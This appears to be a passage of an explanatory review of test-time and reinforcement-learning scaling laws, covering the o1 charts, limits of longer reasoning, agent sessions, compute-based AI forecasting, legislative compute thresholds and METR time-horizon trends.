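*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the trade-off to pretraining by combining Hoffmann's formula with a model of pass@k to choose model size, amount of training data and number of attempts together. The best choice is consistently a small model trained on far more data than is optimal under Hoffmann's rule, because each attempt then takes less compute. But this assumes that a verifier can find the correct attempt, and Springer's results suggest that a model trained this way may be harder to fine-tune.

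### Learned reasoning and o1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In the chain, o1 corrects its mistakes, breaks hard steps into simpler ones and tries another approach when one fails (OpenAI, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024).

OpenAI's o1 announcement includes two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against thinking time. In both, the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which suggests that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, although OpenAI gave no formula and left the numbers off the compute axes.

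Repeated sampling still helped. On the 2024 exams, o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. Selection worked far better here than in Brown's experiment. Selection also mattered in programming. A version of o1 with further training scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's grader then selected among the programs.

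Developers can also train a model to reason at length more cheaply, by fine-tuning it on examples from a stronger model. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that this approach scales worse than methods that use a verifier, whether for RL or for search. The gap grows with the square root of the token budget, provided that training data grow with the budget and the original model's answers vary enough in quality and length. The results of their experiments on mathematics, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, were consistent with this.

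Scaling curves for such imitation models can also be misleading. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the apparent gains from longer thinking came mainly from forcing the models to stop early at the low end of the curve. As that limit is relaxed, performance rises towards the models' ordinary level but not beyond it.

### Thinking time compared with RL compute

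Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts. Both appear to cover about a hundredfold range of compute, but the RL line is only half as steep. A hundred times more thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. If a given gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute as in inference, then

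increase in RL compute = (increase in inference compute)².

A gain from 100 times more inference compute would therefore need about 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord found support for this in a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, in which accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

The figure of 10,000 is approximate, even under its own assumptions. At the o1 chart's slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times more RL compute. At the o3 chart's slope, it would take about 7,000 times more.

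A bigger problem is that the slopes come from only one kind of exam. Its maximum score is 100%, and Ord accepts that the straight lines are probably the middle of S-curves, so they cannot continue far. The hundredfold range was also estimated from axes without numbers. Ord notes that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3 on two other benchmarks. This fits the rule if each model had ten times the RL compute of the one before, but for GPT-5 that increase is an assumption.

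RL compute and inference compute are also not fully separate. Ord himself attributes much of the benefit of RL in early reasoning models to their ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. OpenAI does not say how long o1's chains of thought were at each point on the RL chart. If they grew longer during training, part of the gain on that chart came from extra inference compute.

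The returns to RL also depend on the training recipe. In the runs by Khatri and colleagues, higher numerical precision raised the fitted performance ceiling without extra RL compute. On their typical sigmoid curve, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its eventual gain with about five times more compute, and performance levels off soon after. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) links the value of long reasoning to the RL method. Models trained with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, tended to do best with short chains of thought at every level of difficulty, while others, such as Qwen3, gained from longer ones on hard problems.

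Evidence from small models is also more favorable to RL. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share of total compute for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Ord's ratio is best read as a description of OpenAI's models on AIME, where performance clearly grew more slowly with RL compute than with inference compute.

### Where longer thinking stops helping

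Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, made two 32-billion-parameter models think for 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the better model scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. The final drop is about half a problem, so it is better evidence of a plateau than of harm from longer thinking.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the models "overthink" and abandon correct answers, but their counts are hard to reconcile with their scores. Beyond 8,000 tokens, they recorded more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right, yet accuracy ended a point higher. The effect of difficulty is clearer. On MATH, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for the hardest.

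Longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents several such tasks, designed to produce this effect. Accuracy did not fall in this way on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models and found that 97% of the configurations used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. Hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes, so a low success rate among long answers is not enough to show that length causes the mistakes.

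The gain from extra compute depends on whether the model already has some chance of success. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), 15 to 20 times more compute raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy tasks (from 94.4%), 8.5 points on medium tasks (from 53.0%) and 9.0 points on hard tasks (from 8.4%). This is compatible with the near-zero gain on Snell's hardest questions, which were largely beyond the model's abilities.

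*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit on logic puzzles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on trivial puzzles to 5.7% on puzzles that are hard for humans, and three other models fell to 1% or less, even though the models wrote several times as many tokens on the hard ones. The comparison does not show how the models would have done on the hard puzzles with less reasoning.

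Larger models stay accurate on longer tasks. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding a list of numbers. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the list grew. The length scale of that decline rose as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.69, from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. But larger models' correct answers were not systematically shorter. Compute per token is roughly proportional to model size, so an answer of the same length takes nearly 50 times more compute from the largest model than from the smallest.

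The performance of frontier models can keep rising far beyond the usual test budget before it plateaus. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets. The last column below shows the average gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
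|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

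The small gain on TerminalBench came from a small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones, so testing at a fixed budget can understate the progress between generations. But the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scores also have the same weakness as coverage, because the models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, on most of the benchmarks, needed only one to be correct. In half of the runs, the models were also told whether each answer was correct.

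Agents, which use tools and work through many steps, don't always benefit from a longer session. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most agents improved at first, then levelled off or declined at a point that depended on the model and the subject. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measured this slowdown against repeated sampling. Repeated sampling works like the toy contest that Jones compared with Hex, so the side with ten times as many attempts has odds of 10 to 1 of winning. That is a gain of exactly 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task, as long as a grader can rank the results.

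Liu and colleagues tested four agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster GPU code, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents initially gained more than 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens, but in the pooled results all four were gaining less than that at the largest budgets. Once gains fall below this rate, starting a new session helps more than extending the current one. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions beat a single long session with the same total budget by 264 Elo, a win rate of about 82%. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 Elo, because the short sessions ended while the agent was still improving faster than it would through repeated sampling. On programming-contest tasks, the strongest human contestants improved faster as they worked and overtook the agents within days.

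## What the newer scaling laws mean for forecasts based on compute

Compute-centred forecasting predicts AI capabilities mainly from projected growth in training compute. The forecaster estimates how much developers will spend on a training run and how many FLOP a dollar will buy, then adjusts for better algorithms, which get the same result from less compute:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

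The last step compares this product with an estimate of what some capability requires.

Two reports from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy set out the method most fully. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train a model that would transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra based most of the estimated compute requirement on the human brain, assuming that the model would need roughly as much compute per second as the brain. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years and FLOP per dollar every two and a half, so physical compute would slightly less than double each year. Her median date was about 2050. Actual compute growth has been much faster, at about fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *How far can reasoning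 models scale*.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept this accounting and added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, so that AI can do the rest sooner. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of those tasks by economic value.

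The two reports treated long tasks differently. In Cotra's model, training compute is proportional to the horizon length, the time a model must act before feedback shows whether it did well. If feedback takes an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much compute. This assumes that every training task has to last an hour. If only one example in a thousand had to be that long and the rest lasted one second, the average horizon would be 4.6 seconds. Cotra did not know how far short tasks could replace long ones, and gave a 20% weight to short horizons, 30% to medium, 15% to long and the remaining 35% to other methods. Davidson included the same uncertainty when estimating the 10,000-fold gap.

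Cotra's model fixed the compute needed to run the system, whereas Davidson's let extra compute at inference make up for a smaller training run, up to a limit.

### What a single training figure leaves out

The transfer experiments bear on Cotra's multiplier. Effective data transferred grows with model size, at least for Python, so a larger pretrained model should need fewer examples of a task for which data are scarce. That favours the shorter horizons. Transfer also means that two models with the same total compute can differ greatly on such a task, depending on how much of that compute went into pretraining and which data they were pretrained on. Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer on text prediction, though, and the same exponents may not hold for projects lasting days.

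Because of inference-time compute, forecasters now also have to specify how much compute a model will use on each task when they predict what it will be able to do. In Snell's exchange formula, the trade-off between training and inference compute depends on how heavily the model is used, so there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

Legislation that relies on training compute has the same problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. Compute used for RL counts towards these totals, but compute later used to answer users does not. A model just under the threshold may therefore outperform one above it if it uses much more compute at inference.

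### How long RL compute could outgrow the total

RL compute could grow very quickly at first because it was such a small part of the total. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 with ten times the RL compute. Suppose that RL starts at 1% of training compute and keeps growing tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year. Over four months the total grows by a factor of 1.6, so RL's share rises 6.3-fold. After m months it is

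share = 1% × 6.3^(m/4),

which reaches 100% after ten months. By then RL compute has grown about 316-fold. From there it can grow no faster than the total, and a further hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years. (In practice some compute must still go to pretraining. RL reaches half of the total after eight and a half months.)

The starting share makes surprisingly little difference:

| RL share of training compute at the start | Months until RL would equal the total |
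|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 3.6% (3.75% of pretraining) | 7 |
| 17% (20% of pretraining) | 4 |

The last two rows use different estimates for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that has disclosed the most about its reasoning models. Epoch AI used an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the RL behind DeepSeek-R1, about 20% of the pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related model trained with RL directly after pretraining.

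The lower figure is much better supported. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's training took 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, and that R1 took another 41,000. Performing 6 × 10^23 FLOP in those 142,000 GPU-hours would have required 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second from each GPU, which is above its maximum at 16-bit precision and more than half its maximum at 8-bit. RL normally runs far below the maximum. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak and pretraining 15–35%. Since 3.75% is a share of GPU-hours, R1-Zero's share of FLOP was probably closer to 2%.

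Epoch AI extrapolated the growth in RL compute from o1 to o3 and concluded that RL compute would catch up with total training compute by 2026. Growth in RL compute would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow too. Epoch AI also warned that developers could run out of suitable training problems before they ran out of compute.

The few figures since then suggest that RL compute caught up with pretraining compute roughly on schedule. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart that Ord reads as putting the two at equal levels. In October Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not quite reached it. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute on RL than on pretraining the base model. One launch chart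 and one specialised coding model are weak evidence about the largest labs.

A forecast that counted only pretraining compute would already have been badly wrong. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, the pretraining compute behind these models did not increase for 18 months, while the models improved a great deal.

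### A test of ceilings predicted from pretraining

Pretraining compute may still predict how good a model can become after the later stages. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on thousands of openly available models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid law in the logarithm of pretraining compute to the 98th percentile of scores among models with a given amount of compute. This percentile describes what good post-training can achieve and ignores a few outliers. They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's.

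On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. These were GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), and BBH and MUSR (both mostly reasoning puzzles). The curve drifted somewhat for IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and the ceiling for hard MATH problems kept rising. MATH was also the exception among models released up to March 2026. Its ceiling rose mainly at the high-compute end, so later training methods did not lift every model by the same amount.

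This supports compute-based forecasting outside mathematics less than it seems to, because the test was easier than real forecasting. Most of the periods were only three months long, and Zhang and colleagues left out new models beyond the range of compute already fitted, which are the ones a forecaster needs to predict. Predicting one constant ceiling per benchmark, regardless of compute, gave an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

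The four stable ceilings may have held because the scoring excluded inference-time compute, and not because RL can't improve performance on science or general knowledge. The leaderboard behind the study scores those four benchmarks by the probability that the model assigns to each answer option, so the model can't reason in writing. It can do so on MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks that drifted.

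### The case for a slowdown

Ord draws the most pessimistic conclusion from the newer scaling laws. While RL used little compute, developers could increase it tenfold and barely change total training compute, since going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

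Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation, which used to take about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord takes that gain to be worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. By the squaring rule from the o1 charts, matching it through RL would take a million times more RL compute, or ten years of fourfold annual growth.

The estimate is unreliable because squaring magnifies any error in the first step. Ord cites Jones for the figure of 1,000, but at the rate Jones measured in Hex, 100 times more training is equivalent to only about 230 times more search. Squaring 230 gives about 53,000 instead of a million. At fourfold growth a year, the wait would still be nearly eight years, so the conclusion holds even with the much smaller number. Changes in RL methods could affect it much more.

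The other half of the argument is about who pays. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably developed from. It separates the improvement at equal answer length from the improvement that came with longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
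|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning on every query, so having more customers does not lower the cost of reasoning per query. Ord doubts that ordinary subscribers, who pay about a dollar a day, would ever pay more than about ten dollars a day.

In the discussion below Ord's post, one critic replied that RL also raises the level at which extra inference stops helping, and that no realistic amount of thinking would bring the pretrained version of Grok 4 up to the finished one. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful but said users still have to pay for it. The critic expected users to pay, since a model that can finish longer projects is worth more. Scaling laws can't settle this part of the disagreement, because it depends on what customers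 will pay.

### Cost per task and the logarithmic axis

Charts of inference scaling make it easy to miss how much compute each gain requires. Ord explains why in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for Forethought. Most readers know logarithmic axes from charts such as Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential progress. In the o1 charts, the horizontal axis, which shows compute, is logarithmic instead, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute.

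Ord's example is o3's result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The high-compute version scored 88% at about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person could do the task for $3. It used over a thousand times more inference compute than the cheapest o1 setting on the same chart, so the jump from o1's 32% is weak evidence of how much better o3 was at equal cost. Ord assumed that algorithms and chips together would cut costs fourfold a year, so he expected the thousandfold gap to take about five years to close.

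Prices have fallen faster than that. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. The cost fell even faster on ARC-AGI itself. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at under $12 per task.

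Benchmarks probably exaggerate the trend because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. But the direction of the trend still matters for Ord's argument, because it means that although the first person to get a new capability pays an exponential price for it, many others get it cheaply within a year or two.

### What time horizons add

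If RL had been driving progress and had then run out of room to scale, progress should have slowed in 2026. The best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model's estimated chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model takes, and the model is usually much faster than the people.

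The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and rapid growth in RL compute sped this up only moderately at first. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025, with no very large jumps despite the large increases in RL. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted a return towards seven months during 2026 and 2027, once RL had become a sizeable part of spending.

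The predicted slowdown has not happened so far. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two endpoints imply a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the fitted trend, though the tasks changed in between.

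Even forecasters who followed the trend closely found it hard to predict. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By March this looked far too low, and Cotra guessed more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure is much nearer the original forecast, although the older task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours and the new one is not strictly comparable.

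The exact time horizons are less reliable than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work is harder for models than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long, and OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly than the trend between June and October. In METR's own tests of judgment, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations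 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). RL works best where a program can check the answer, so the rapid growth on METR's checkable tasks partly reflects RL's advantage on such tasks.

Even on those tasks, the trend does not refute Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference. The exchange rate describes the effect of increasing one kind of compute while everything else stays fixed, whereas the time horizon reflects everything changing together, including algorithms, prices and total compute. By Ord's rule, a fivefold fall in the cost of a given capability does as much for a user on a fixed budget as a 25-fold increase in RL compute. Low returns to RL are therefore compatible with fast progress. Ord's forecast fails only if Ord mistakes the weakening of one source of progress for an overall slowdown, and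 Ord told critics that the main claim was narrower, that compute scaling will help less than it used to.

AI-assisted research may now be making up the difference. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times and that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Davidson's model includes this feedback loop, which Cotra's 2020 forecast left out. Outsiders cannot yet use METR's assessment to estimate how strong the loop is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
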